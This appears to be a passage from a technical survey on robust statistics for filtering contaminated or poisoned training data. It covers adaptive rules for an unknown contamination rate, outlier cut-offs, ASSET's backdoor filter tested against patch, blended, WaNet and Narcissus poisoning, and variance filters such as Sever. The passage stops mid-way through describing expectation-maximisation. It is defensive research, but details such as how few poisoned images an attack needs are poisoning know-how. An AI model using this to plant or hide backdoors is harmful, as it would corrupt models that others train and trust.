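The top three intervals overlap between −0.05 and 0.35. The interval for β = 0.05 lies entirely above that range, so the rule stops at 0.1 and returns some point within the range. A cluster of bad examples near 1 could have misled the estimator at both of the two lowest rates, so the close agreement between those two estimates is no reason to trust them.

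The returned point is at most twice as far from the truth as the best guarantee that holds on the grid allows. Let β* be the smallest rate on the grid that is at least ε. The guarantee holds for β* and every larger rate, so the balls for those rates all contain the truth and share at least one point. The rule selects the smallest rate for which the balls at that rate and above share a point, so it stops at β* or below. The returned point therefore lies in the ball for β*, as does the truth. Both are within f(β*) of the ball's centre, so they are at most 2f(β*) apart.

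No method that uses only the estimates and their radii can improve on the factor of 2. Let f(β) = β, and suppose the estimates are 0 at an assumed rate of 1 and 1.01 at an assumed rate of 0.01. (A contamination rate of 1 makes no sense, but the argument depends only on the geometry.) The true value could be 1, with a right radius of 0.01, or −1, with a right radius of 1. An answer that is always within c times the right radius of the true value must be within 0.01c of 1 and within c of −1. Since 1 and −1 are 2 apart, c is at least 2/1.01, or about 1.98. Replacing 0.01 with smaller numbers brings this lower bound as close to 2 as desired.

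Computing a point that lies in several balls at once can be hard in many dimensions, so Jain and colleagues give a simpler version that only measures distances between pairs of estimates. It picks the smallest β whose estimate is within f(β) + f(β₂) of the estimate at every larger rate β₂, and returns that estimate. In the example it returns 0.15, again at β = 0.1.

The simpler version has a factor of 3 in its error bound. The estimate at β* passes the test, because it and every estimate at a larger rate are within their own radii of the truth. So the chosen rate β̂ is at most β*. The chosen estimate is within f(β̂) + f(β*) of the estimate at β*, which is within f(β*) of the truth. Since f(β̂) is no larger than f(β*), the total error is at most 3f(β*).

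The grid adds little to these factors when neighbouring rates differ by a factor of 1.1, since β* is then at most 1.1 times ε, unless ε is below the bottom of the grid. Covering rates from 0.4 down to 0.001 takes 64 runs at that spacing. Halving the rate each time takes ten runs, but β* can then be nearly twice ε.

This way of choosing is a form of Lepski's method, which Oleg Lepski developed in the early 1990s for estimating curves of unknown smoothness. His method compares a series of estimates, from cautious to ambitious, and takes the most ambitious one that is consistent, within the known error bounds, with all the more cautious ones. The pairwise rule makes the same comparison, with the assumed contamination rate in place of smoothness. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, cite the rule as an application of Lepski's method and say that the approach works for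 most robust estimation problems. Some problems don't need it. For example, the median is a good robust estimate of the centre of a normal distribution and requires no assumed rate.

### From an estimate to a filter

Jain and colleagues' method returns an estimate but doesn't identify which examples to remove. The rate at which the rule stops can be far too low to use as a removal fraction. If 20% of the examples are bad but happen not to shift the average, the estimates may agree all the way down the grid, and the rule will stop at the lowest rate.

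The stopping point gives a lower bound on ε. In the example, if ε were 0.05 or less, the intervals for 0.05 and all larger rates would contain the true value and therefore overlap. They don't, so ε must be above 0.05. The table doesn't show that ε is below 0.1, because an estimate can be close to the others even when its guarantee fails.

The method also needs f(β) with its constants, but theoretical results often give only the order of magnitude. Overstating f is fairly harmless because it only loosens the guarantee, but understating it can leave the true value outside the balls. Sometimes f depends on the quantity being estimated, as with the density of links in a random network. In that case, Jain and colleagues make a crude estimate at the highest assumed contamination rate and use it to calculate the radii.

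They left regression and gradient descent as open problems. This matters for training sets because neural networks learn by gradient descent, and someone cleaning data for a neural network usually has no formula for how far the trained model can be from one trained on clean data.

### When the spread is unknown too

The method fails when a second quantity is also unknown. Suppose the task is to estimate the mean of a clean distribution with standard deviation σ. If the contamination rate ε is known but σ is not, trimming a fraction ε of the examples from each end gives an error of order σ√ε. If σ is known but ε is not, the same accuracy can be reached by repeatedly removing the example farthest from the mean until the remaining spread is typical of clean data. Some filters use this stopping rule. Jain and colleagues show that no comparable method works when both ε and σ are unknown.

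A simple example shows that no estimator can guarantee an error of order σ√ε when both the clean data's standard deviation σ and the contamination rate ε are unknown. Suppose 90% of the observations are 0 and 10% are 21. The zeros may be the clean data, in which case the true mean is 0, σ is 0 and ε is 10%. Alternatively, every observation may be clean, in which case the true mean is 2.1 and ε is 0. Since σ√ε is zero in both cases, the estimate would have to equal both 0 and 2.1. Allowing an additional error of 1 doesn't help, because no number is within 1 of both means. The same argument rules out any larger fixed allowance if 21 is replaced with a large enough value.

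People who filter training data often know neither the contamination rate nor how widely clean scores vary. If a group of high-scoring examples makes up 10% of a dataset, it might be poison or an unusual but legitimate kind of data, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The cost of certainty

In the five-rate example, the error of the returned point is guaranteed to be at most 0.4 if ε is 0.1, but only at most 0.8 if ε is 0.15. The user cannot tell which bound applies, so the estimate has no error bar, although it may be a good one.

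Luo and Gao asked how short a valid error bar can be. A 95% confidence interval is a range, calculated from the data, that contains the true value at least 95% of the time. They considered n observations from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, contaminated at an unknown rate ε of up to 5%, and required the interval to be valid for every such rate and every kind of bad example. If ε is known, the shortest possible interval has a length of order

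1/√n + ε.

If it is unknown, the order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The second expression shrinks extremely slowly. Halving 1/√(log n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 observations to 10 quadrillion. Even when the data are clean (ε = 0), the length is still of order 1/√(log n), because the interval has to allow for possible contamination.

The reason is that bad examples can disguise one mean as another. Luo and Gao's clearest case uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. Suppose 95% of the data are clean and centred on a small number r, and the other 5% have the density

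q(x) = 10e^(−|x|) − 9.5e^(−|x − r|).

The mixture is then exactly a clean Laplace distribution centred on 0. The contamination's density must be non-negative everywhere, which holds as long as r is at most ln(1/0.95), about 0.051. Someone with clean data centred on 0 therefore can't rule out a true centre of 0.051, however much data they have. With a million observations known to be clean, the usual interval around the median would be about 0.004 long.

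The same trick works only approximately for the normal distribution. Its tails fall so quickly that, far enough out, a curve centred on r is many times higher than one centred on 0, and the bad examples would need a negative density to make up the difference. But a sample of n observations contains almost nothing beyond a distance of order √(log n), so the bad examples only have to make up the difference within that distance. They can do so for any r below some constant divided by √(log n), which explains the logarithm in the formula.

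Luo and Gao use the tails of the data to build an interval that achieves this order. For a chosen distance t, they find the low score that a small share of the observations fall below, and add t to estimate the mean. The share is twice the normal tail area beyond t. Bad examples at the low end can lower this estimate without limit. But the estimate exceeds the true mean by at most 2/t, because at least 95% of the data are clean and enough of the clean data lie in the lower tail. Subtracting 2/t therefore gives a valid lower limit. The upper tail gives an upper limit in the same way. Luo and Gao repeat this for all distances t in a range that widens as the sample grows, and keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. The formula doesn't use ε, but the interval is shorter when there is less contamination because the distant tails are more informative.

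The orders of magnitude hide large constants. For clean data, Luo and Gao's formulas give roughly these lengths for a 95% interval, in standard deviations:

| Observations | Textbook interval, if the data are known to be clean | Interval around the median, assuming ε = 5% | Interval valid for any ε up to 5%, built from the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0039 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

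With these constants, it is better to assume the worst case of 5% contamination and use the median. The interval built from the tails becomes shorter only at sample sizes far beyond any real dataset. Luo and Gao chose the constants to make the proof work, and someone could probably improve them. Their lower limit on the length also contains an unspecified constant, so the theorem doesn't determine how much longer the interval must be for a million normal observations when the contamination rate is unknown. The Laplace calculation has no unspecified constant, and in that case the interval must be at least thirteen times as long.

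How much an unknown contamination rate ε lengthens the confidence interval depends heavily on the distribution's tails. For the Laplace distribution and anything with heavier tails, the interval never shrinks below a fixed length. For some bounded distributions, it shrinks as a power of 1/n + ε, where n is the sample size. If ε is known, the length is of order 1/√n + ε for nearly all of these distributions. Training losses often have a long upper tail, so they probably belong with the harder cases.

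A lower cap on the contamination rate ε helps more than extra data. The length of the confidence interval for clean data falls roughly in proportion to the cap, and if the cap is about 1/√n, not knowing ε lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor. For 100,000 examples, this requires being sure that no more than about 0.3% are bad.

Not knowing the standard deviation makes matters worse, much as in Jain and colleagues' counterexample. Luo and Gao give these orders for the shortest interval:

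| | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| σ known | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ(1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) |
| σ unknown | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ |

In the bottom right cell, more data doesn't help, even if σ is known to within a factor of two. This is because a slightly narrower normal curve, scaled down a little, fits under a wider one even when their centres differ somewhat, and bad examples can fill the gap exactly. Even when σ is known exactly, the interval stops shrinking with more data if an attacker can delete clean examples as well as add bad ones.

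### Proportions, regression and high dimensions

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that not knowing the contamination rate ε can make estimation anywhere from no harder to prohibitively hard, depending on the kind of contamination allowed.

For yes-or-no data like the list at the start of this section, the interval can never be shorter than 0.1, because it has to include both 0 and 0.1. Cho and colleagues show that the interval can be shorter when answers are grouped by worker. If n crowd workers each answer m questions, and an unknown share of the workers answer arbitrarily, the length of the interval is the Luo–Gao expression divided by √m, plus a term of order 1/m, unless the proportion of yeses is close to 0 or 1. Asking each worker more questions therefore shortens the interval much faster than hiring more workers. The interval can also be shorter when the proportion is close to 0 or 1.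 For example, if 1,000 single answers are all no, and fewer than half are contaminated, a 95% interval for the clean proportion runs only from 0 to about 1.5%. In a closely related model of a random network, where the contaminated nodes can have any links, the interval can't get shorter as ε falls.

In linear regression, not knowing the contamination rate doesn't always increase the order of a confidence interval's length. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) studies a linear model in which an unknown share ε of the errors in the outcome are arbitrary but unrelated to the input features. Its interval for a single coefficient has a length of order 1/(√n(1 − ε)), the best possible even when ε is known. Contaminating half of the errors only doubles it. This is possible because errors unrelated to the inputs can't create a false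 slope.

That assumption suits labels damaged at random, such as prices with misplaced decimal points, but not mislabelling that is more common for some kinds of input than others, or backdoors, where the attacker chooses the input and the label together.

*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) restricts the bad examples differently. In this model, a bad example can have any underlying value, but the measurement adds the same normal noise to every example, clean or bad. The worked example fits this model because its clean and bad scores have the same spread. The shared noise makes bad examples harder to disguise as clean ones, and for clean data the interval's length is of order σ/n^(1/4). With 10,000 observations and constants ignored, this is 0.1σ, compared with 0.01σ when ε is known and about 0.33σ under Huber's model. If σ is also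 unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order σ/n^(1/8), or about 0.32σ.

The user has to commit beforehand to the assumption that the noise is shared in order to get the shorter interval. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid for everything Huber's model allows can't also be that short when the noise is shared.

Filters based on a neural network's representations work in hundreds of dimensions, where computation is an obstacle as well as data. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best confidence set for the mean of d-dimensional normal data has a diameter of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)), much like the one-dimensional result. But the paper's method for constructing this set is infeasible because it checks every possible direction. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of algorithms, achieving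 a diameter of 1/√m takes either exponentially many steps or a number of samples that grows like d to a power proportional to m. If that power were exactly m, a diameter of one half with 512-dimensional representations would require 512⁴, or about 69 billion, examples. This barrier doesn't apply to estimating the mean without an error bar, which efficient algorithms can do about as accurately without knowing ε as with it.

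Sometimes a user knows roughly how reliable each source of data is, even without knowing which examples are bad. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study this case, in which every example has its own known probability of being corrupted. To estimate the mean of data that lie within fixed limits, it is enough, up to a constant factor, to discard every example whose probability exceeds a threshold t and average the rest. The best threshold is the one that minimises

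1/(number of examples kept) + t².

Suppose one source supplies 1,000 examples with a 1% chance of corruption, and another supplies 100,000 with a 20% chance. Keeping only the small source gives 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, and keeping both gives about 0.04. The rule picks the smaller value, so it discards 99% of the data, even though 80% of the discarded examples are clean. The corruption probabilities only have to be right to within a constant factor, so a record of each source's past errors may be enough to estimate them.

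## Cut-offs from the centre and spread of the scores

The simplest adaptive cut-offs need neither an assumed contamination rate nor verified examples. They measure where most scores lie and how widely they spread, then remove examples that score far above the rest. These measurements include the scores of the bad examples, which can distort the cut-off.

### Masking

The best-known rule removes every example with a score above

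mean + 3 × standard deviation.

Bad examples raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off, so the bad examples can fall below it. Statisticians call this masking. In the worked example, where clean scores centre on 0 and bad scores on 3, contamination of 10% raises the overall mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.35. The cut-off is then 4.34, and only 9% of the bad examples score above it.

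The rule works little better when the bad examples are easier to spot. If their scores centred on 10, a cut-off of 5 would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the rule would cut at 10.5 and catch only 31% of the bad examples. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean, so if 10% or more of the examples share one extreme score, the rule removes none of them, however extreme that score is.

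The usual remedy replaces the mean and standard deviation with measures that a minority of extreme scores can't move far. The median replaces the mean. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median, replaces the standard deviation. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data, so the rule becomes

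median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

In the worked example, the median is 0.14 and the scaled MAD is 1.14, which gives a cut-off of 3.56 and a recall of 29%. When the bad scores are centred on 10, the cut-off hardly changes and the rule catches nearly all of them.

The interquartile rule, familiar from box plots, uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, which have a quarter of the scores below and above them respectively. It cuts at

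Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

High-scoring bad examples can move Q3 without limit once they make up a quarter of the data, while the median and MAD hold out until they make up half. For 100,000 examples at 10% contamination, the expected results are roughly these:

| Rule | Cut-off | Bad examples removed, of 10,000 | Clean examples removed, of 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 4.34 | 910 | 1 |
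| Median and scaled MAD | 3.56 | 2,880 | 17 |
| Interquartile rule | 3.28 | 3,900 | 47 |
| Three standard deviations, clean data known exactly | 3.00 | 5,000 | 120 |
| Best cut-off if a bad example costs ten times a clean one | 1.46 | 9,380 | 6,430 |

Masking explains only part of the shortfall. Even with the exact mean and standard deviation of the clean data, a cut-off at three standard deviations would miss half of the bad examples. The multiple of 3 is a convention that doesn't depend on how common or harmful bad examples are.

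### Fixed multiples in large datasets

A cut-off at a fixed multiple of the spread removes a fixed share of clean data, so the number of clean examples lost grows with the dataset. In a normal distribution, 0.135% of the data lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. A cut-off there removes about 135 clean examples from a dataset of 100,000 and 13,500 from one of ten million.

Raising the multiple as the dataset grows lowers recall. To remove only one clean example on average, the cut-off has to be 4.26 for 100,000 examples and 5.20 for ten million. The bad examples' scores still centre on 3, so recall falls from 10% to 1.4%.

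Within a moderate range, the exact multiple may not matter much. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a method that estimates how an outcome depends on a dose and discards data points more than three MADs from a fitted curve. In a sweep from 2 to 5 MADs on three simulated datasets, the default of 3 always came within 25% of the best result. That test measured the quality of the final estimate, which can be good even when many bad examples remain.

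### Skewed scores

Training losses and many other suspicion scores have a long upper tail, so a clean example can lie far above the median. If clean scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the interquartile rule cuts at 3.03 and removes 4.8% of the clean examples, compared with 0.35% for normally distributed scores.

Adjusted outlyingness, which Guy Brys, Mia Hubert and Peter Rousseeuw used in 2005, corrects for this with a robust measure of skewness called the medcouple. For each pair made up of one score above the median and one below, take the difference between their distances from the median and divide it by the sum of those distances. The medcouple M is the median of the results. It is 0 for symmetric data and approaches 1 as the upper tail gets longer. For data skewed upwards, a common version moves the upper limit of the interquartile rule to

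Q3 + 1.5 × e^(3M) × (Q3 − Q1).

The adjusted outlyingness of a score above the median is its distance from the median divided by the distance from the median to this limit, so a score at the limit has a value of 1. For the exponential distribution, M is exactly 1/3, which moves the limit from 3.03 to 5.87, and only 0.28% of clean examples score above the new limit.

An alternative is to transform the scores before applying a cut-off. *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video* (2016) takes the logarithm of 0.1 plus each outlyingness value, which makes most of the values look closer to normally distributed. It then applies the median-and-MAD rule with a multiple of about 2.58.

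*SHIFT* proposes, as future work, fitting a generalised Pareto distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the largest tenth of the distances and setting the cut-off so that, under the fit, a chosen share of all distances lies above it. For a share of 0.27%, the cut-off is about 3.6s above the start of the top tenth if the tail is exponential, and about 6.5s above it if the tail is heavier, with shape parameter 0.3, where s is the scale of the fitted tail.

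All of these corrections can treat contamination as skewness, because a group of high-scoring bad examples also lengthens the upper tail. The Pareto fit is especially prone to this error. In the worked example at 10% contamination, more than four fifths of the examples in the top tenth are bad, so the fitted tail would mostly describe the bad examples.

### Comparing the observed tail with the expected one

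Another option is to ask how many more high scores there are than clean data would produce. Daniel Gervini and Víctor Yohai introduced such a cut-off in 2002 for regression. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2014) applies it to each variable of a dataset, using the size of each deviation in either direction. For suspicion scores, where only high values matter, the steps are:

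1. Subtract the median from every score and divide by the scaled MAD.
2. Choose a reference distribution for clean scores, such as the standard normal, and find the point η that 5% of it exceeds.
3. At every value t from η upwards, subtract the share of the reference distribution above t from the share of observed scores above t.
4. Call the largest such excess d, or set d to zero if there is no excess anywhere.
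5. Remove the fraction d of examples with the highest scores.

In the worked example at 10% contamination, the largest excess occurs at about t = 1.9, where 8.5% of the observed scores lie above t, compared with 2.9% expected under the normal distribution. The filter therefore removes the top 5.6% of examples, those scoring above 2.88. This catches 55% of the bad examples, nearly twice the recall of the median-and-MAD rule, but also removes about 180 clean ones.

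It still removes far fewer examples than there are bad ones. Bad examples with ordinary scores add nothing to the tail, and some masking remains because bad examples inflate the MAD. Like Patra and Sen's estimate, the excess behaves as a lower bound on the contamination rate as long as the reference distribution is correct.

If the data are all clean, the excess is only sampling noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows. With the right reference distribution and a known centre and spread, the filter would remove about 55 of 100,000 clean examples and 550 of ten million, while a cut at three standard deviations would remove 135 and 13,500. *Robust estimation of multivariate location and scatter* shows that the share of clean data removed tends to zero if the reference distribution's tail is at least as heavy as the real one. *Multivariate Location and Scatter Matrix Estimation Under Cellwise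 and Casewise Contamination* (2016) proves the same for a version with a normal reference and the 5% starting point.

If clean scores are exponential and the reference is normal, the filter finds an excess of more than 10% and removes that much of a clean dataset. More data will not correct this error. *Robust regression estimation and inference* (2015) uses an exponential reference and treats the upper and lower tails separately. It also reports tests of several heavier-tailed Pareto distributions, in which the exponential struck a good balance between catching outliers and sparing clean data.

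Peter Filzmoser, Robert Garrett and Clemens Reimann adapted the idea in 2005 to geochemical samples with many measurements each. They calculated each sample's squared distance from a robust estimate of the centre, scaled by a robust estimate of the spread in each direction. They compared these distances with a chi-squared distribution, which normal data roughly follow, and ignored any excess of large distances small enough to be sampling noise. For n samples in a few dimensions, the limit was about 0.24/√n as a fraction of the samples. With 100,000 samples, the filter would remove nothing unless at least 75 or so more samples than expected had large distances.

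### ASSET's Gaussian cut-off

A backdoor filter can also start from examples that are probably clean and flag the others that don't fit. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) trains a detector model to separate the scores of clean and poisoned images. One training step makes the detector's outputs flat on a small set of images known to be clean. The next step raises its loss on suspicious images from the training set. Clean training images resemble the known clean ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them, while poisoned images end up with a high loss.

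Pan and colleagues found that fitting a mixture of two Gaussians (normal distributions), one for each group, is a natural way to cut such scores but fails when poison is rare. The clean losses often have more than one peak, and using both Gaussians for two large clean peaks can raise the likelihood of the whole dataset more than using one for a handful of poisoned images. A maximum-likelihood fit then places the boundary within the clean data.

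Their alternative fits only one Gaussian:

1. Discard the half of the examples with the highest losses. If the score ranks well and no more than half of the data are poisoned, only clean examples remain.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the remaining losses.
3. Return to the full dataset and remove the examples with high losses at which the fitted density is below 10⁻⁶.

For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the density falls to 10⁻⁶ at 5.1 standard deviations from the mean. The only assumption about the contamination rate is that it is at most 50%. Density depends on the units, so 10⁻⁶ doesn't automatically carry over to other scores. For example, multiplying every loss by 1,000 would move the cut-off from 5.1 to 3.5 standard deviations.

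Pan and colleagues say that the cut keeps examples with a probability above 99.99% of coming from the fitted Gaussian, but that Gaussian is fitted only to the lower half of the scores. They argue that it is close to the full clean distribution because training has squeezed the clean losses together. If the clean scores are more spread out, the lower half is too narrow and too low to represent them. For a clean standard normal distribution, the lower half has a mean of −0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, which puts the cut-off at 2.32 and removes 1% of the clean data. In the worked example at 10% contamination, the same method would cut at about 2.54, removing 68% of the bad examples and 500 clean ones. That is a decent result, but it is partly due to a poor fit that happens to lower the cut-off.

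On the losses it was designed for, the rule worked at very different contamination rates. Pan and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with either a small patch or a faint pattern blended over the whole image:

| Contamination rate | Poisoned images | Left after filtering, patch | Recall, patch | Left after filtering, blended | Recall, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 84% |
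| 1% | 500 | 17 | 96.6% | 2 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 13 | 99.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 7 | 99.9% | 13 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 4 | >99.9% | 8 | >99.9% |

At most 17 poisoned images survived in any run. Pan and colleagues found that about 30 were enough for an attack success rate above 30%.

They give false-removal rates for only some of these runs. At 5% contamination the rate was 0.55% for the patch and 0.00% for the blended pattern, and at 20% it was 0.03% for the patch. (Another of their tables lists 5.24% for the patch at 5%. Two tables agree on 0.55%, so the higher figure may be a slip.)

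Other attacks led to more clean images being removed. Against WaNet, which warps images slightly, recall was 90.7% at 10% contamination, and the false-removal rate was 8.09%, or about 3,600 clean images. Against Narcissus, which adds a faint optimised pattern and leaves labels correct, recall was 92% at 0.05% contamination. The false-removal rate was only 0.34%, but that still meant removing about 170 clean images to catch 23 poisoned ones.

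Much of this success probably comes from the score. ASSET normally runs a preliminary filter on each small batch of training images, and raises the loss only on those with an adjusted outlyingness of at least 2. This limit is strict so that the selected images are mostly poisoned. When Pan and colleagues left this filter out, recall for the patch at 5% contamination fell from 99.5% to 39%, and the false-removal rate rose to 37%. The same Gaussian rule was still used for the final cut, but the scores no longer separated the poisoned images from the clean ones. ASSET also depends on the purity of its trusted set.

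### Filtering by variance in many dimensions

The rules so far use scores that are calculated once. When each example is a list of hundreds of numbers, a filter can recalculate the scores after each round of removals, which helps with bad examples that look normal individually.

Suppose clean examples have 500 coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all of them lie about √500, or 22.4, from the centre. A tight cluster of bad examples at the same distance would pass any distance cut-off that keeps the clean examples. But if the cluster makes up 10% of the data, it moves the overall average by 2.24 and raises the variance in the cluster's direction from 1 to about 46.

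If bad examples make up a fraction ε of the data and lie together at a distance D from the clean centre, they move the average by Δ = εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)Δ²/ε to the variance. They therefore can't move the average far without creating a large variance in some direction, so if no direction has too much variance, the average must be fairly accurate, even if some bad examples remain.

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, turn this into a filter, assuming the data have been scaled so that the clean variance is known:

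1. Calculate the average of the current examples and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data allow, stop and return the average.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the centre along that direction.
4. Find a distance that more examples exceed than clean data would allow, and remove the examples beyond it.
5. Start again with the examples that are left.

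Tran and colleagues' backdoor filter is much like one round of this procedure run within each class, except that it removes a preset number of examples instead of using steps 2 and 4.

If the only thing known about the clean data is a limit on their variance, step 4 has no reliable tail to use for comparison. The filter can then pick the cut-off at random, for instance by making each example's chance of removal proportional to its squared distance from the centre. When the variance is far too large, the bad examples account for most of the total squared distance, so each round removes more bad examples than clean ones on average. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total number removed is then at most a constant times the number of bad examples. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes a more general version that assigns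 each example a weight, with at least half of the total weight on bad examples. A filter can use these weights as removal probabilities, or reduce the influence of suspicious examples instead of discarding them.

These filters are designed to give an accurate average, not to find every bad example, and they can remove legitimate data. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise to genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, in which the two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Their filter removed most of the noise and recovered the map, but it also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four data points came from Turkey, so there was little evidence that they belonged.

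### Where the assumed rate enters

The assumed rate β affects the limit on the variance in step 2. Removing a few points changes the variance of even a clean dataset, and the limit has to allow for this. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, require that removing any fraction ε of clean data with variance σ² moves the average by at most σδ and leaves the variance in every direction within σ²δ²/ε of σ². For normal data δ is of order ε√(ln(1/ε)), so the allowance needed is of order ε ln(1/ε).

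Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, report that the published code for the 2017 filter uses a limit of

1 + 3β ln(1/β)

for data with a clean variance of 1. This is 1.69 for an assumed rate of 10% and 1.14 for an assumed rate of 1%. If β is too high, the filter tolerates more variance and can stop early.

The removal step can also depend on the assumed contamination rate, β. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the original theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its constants were too conservative. They therefore tuned the tail test by trial and error until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of the data. This greatly improved accuracy, but the number of removals then depends on β almost as directly as it would with a fixed removal fraction.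 Another filter, quantum entropy scoring, examines several directions at once. Its code removes β/2 of the data in each round, and the variance limit determines the number of rounds.

With too little data, these limits fail even when β is right. The largest variance over all directions is higher in a sample than in the distribution it came from, because some of the many directions will look spread out by chance. For clean normal data with n examples in d dimensions and a true variance of 1, it is about (1 + √(d/n))². For the 5,000 images in one class of CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional representations, this gives 1.74, which is above the limit of 1.69, so the filter would keep removing clean images.

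Anderson and Phillips replaced the limit with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

and set t to 10 to make false alarms very unlikely. This limit doesn't contain the contamination rate. In a simulation with 500 examples in 500 dimensions, 10% of them bad, the plain average had an error of 2.47. The original filter made this much worse, with an error of 13.49, while the new limit reduced it to 1.07. The same change took quantum entropy scoring from 20.81 to 1.04. The removal steps still used an assumed rate, but the best methods depended little on its value as long as it was at least the true rate.

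The higher limit makes small amounts of poisoned data harder to find. For the CIFAR-10 class, the limit is about 2.14. A cluster containing 1% of the images would have to lie roughly ten standard deviations of the clean data from the centre to exceed it.

### A known clean spread in place of the rate

Filters of this kind usually fix the number of examples they may remove and try to make the variance small. Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli (2021), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions*, instead fix the largest variance that clean data could plausibly have and look for the smallest number of removals that brings the data within it. Their method therefore estimates the contamination rate and doesn't need it as an input.

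Finding the smallest set of examples to remove is computationally infeasible, so the algorithm can remove fractions of examples and minimises the total amount removed. It starts from the median of each coordinate, finds the removals needed around that centre, recalculates the average and repeats. The user still has to supply σ², an upper bound on the clean variance in any direction, and an upper bound on the contamination rate, which can be any value from the true rate up to just under 29%. Apart from sampling error, the error is of order σ√ε, where ε is the true contamination rate.

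Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on two clusters of bad examples placed at the same distance from the centre as the clean data. Liu, Deshmukh and Veeravalli (2020), in *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization*, had used the same arrangement to argue that a filter that works in one direction at a time may remove many clean points. With 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions and 20% contamination, the average error was 0.131 for the standard filter and 0.013 for the new method. But the researchers took σ from the clean examples and used the true error of the initial median to set another parameter, so the comparison shows how the method performs with information that a user would not have.

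A one-dimensional version shows how much depends on σ. In the worked example at 10% contamination, removing the highest scores until the remaining variance is 1, the true clean value, gives a cut-off of 2.33. This cut-off catches 75% of the bad examples and removes about 900 clean ones. The method does much better than the median-and-MAD rule in this example, and it does not require an assumed contamination rate.

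Suppose the user is wrong about the clean variance by 10%. The filter would remove about 1,900 examples from a dataset of 100,000 with no bad examples if the assumed variance were 0.9. If it were 1.1, the filter would remove nothing at 1% contamination, because the 1,000 bad examples raise the overall variance only to 1.09. The user has to know the clean variance more precisely when bad examples are rarer.

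Anderson and Phillips saw this problem in high dimensions. One published method often underestimated the spread so badly that even clean data exceeded the variance limit, and the filters that relied on it failed badly. They preferred a simple estimate from all the data. It tends to be too high, but removing obvious extreme points first makes it more accurate.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia note that essentially the same filter works when σ² is unknown but ε is given, because a limit on the number of removals can then replace a limit on the variance. Jain and colleagues' counterexample rules out a comparable guarantee when both σ² and ε are unknown.

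*Sever* (2018) extends variance filtering from estimating averages to training models. It trains a model on all the data and calculates each example's gradient (how training on it would change the model). It then finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and scores each example by the squared distance of its gradient from the average along that direction. If the gradients vary too much, it removes high-scoring examples and trains again. Each round either ends the process or removes at least one example, so it must eventually stop.

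*Sever* guarantees that the average gradient over clean data is within order σ₀√ε of zero, apart from the error of the training algorithm. This gradient would be zero at a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the clean loss. The user has to supply σ₀, a limit on how much clean gradients vary, but its value is usually unknown for a neural network and changes as the network trains.

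## Cut-offs from mixture models fitted to the scores

Rules based on the centre and spread describe the clean scores and treat whatever lies far above them as suspect. A mixture model describes the bad scores as well. It assumes that every score comes from one of two groups, so that the density of all the scores is

g(s) = (1 − ε)p(s) + εq(s),

where p describes the clean group and q the bad one. A program chooses ε and the centre and spread of each group together, so that g matches the observed scores as closely as possible. The contamination rate is then an output of the fit and the user doesn't have to supply it. Unlike Huber's model, a mixture model gets an answer by assuming a shape for each group, usually a Gaussian curve, and a wrong shape can lead to a wrong rate.

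### Fitting the two groups

The standard fitting method is expectation-maximisation. It starts from rough guesses for the five unknowns (ε, two centres and two spreads) and alternates between two steps:

1. For each example, calculate the probability that it is bad, given the current guesses: εq(s) / [(1 − ε)p(s) + εq(s)].
2. Update the guesses, counting each example partly towards each group. The new ε is the average of these probabilities. The new centre and spread of the bad group are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, weighted by the same probabilities. The clean group uses the remaining weights.

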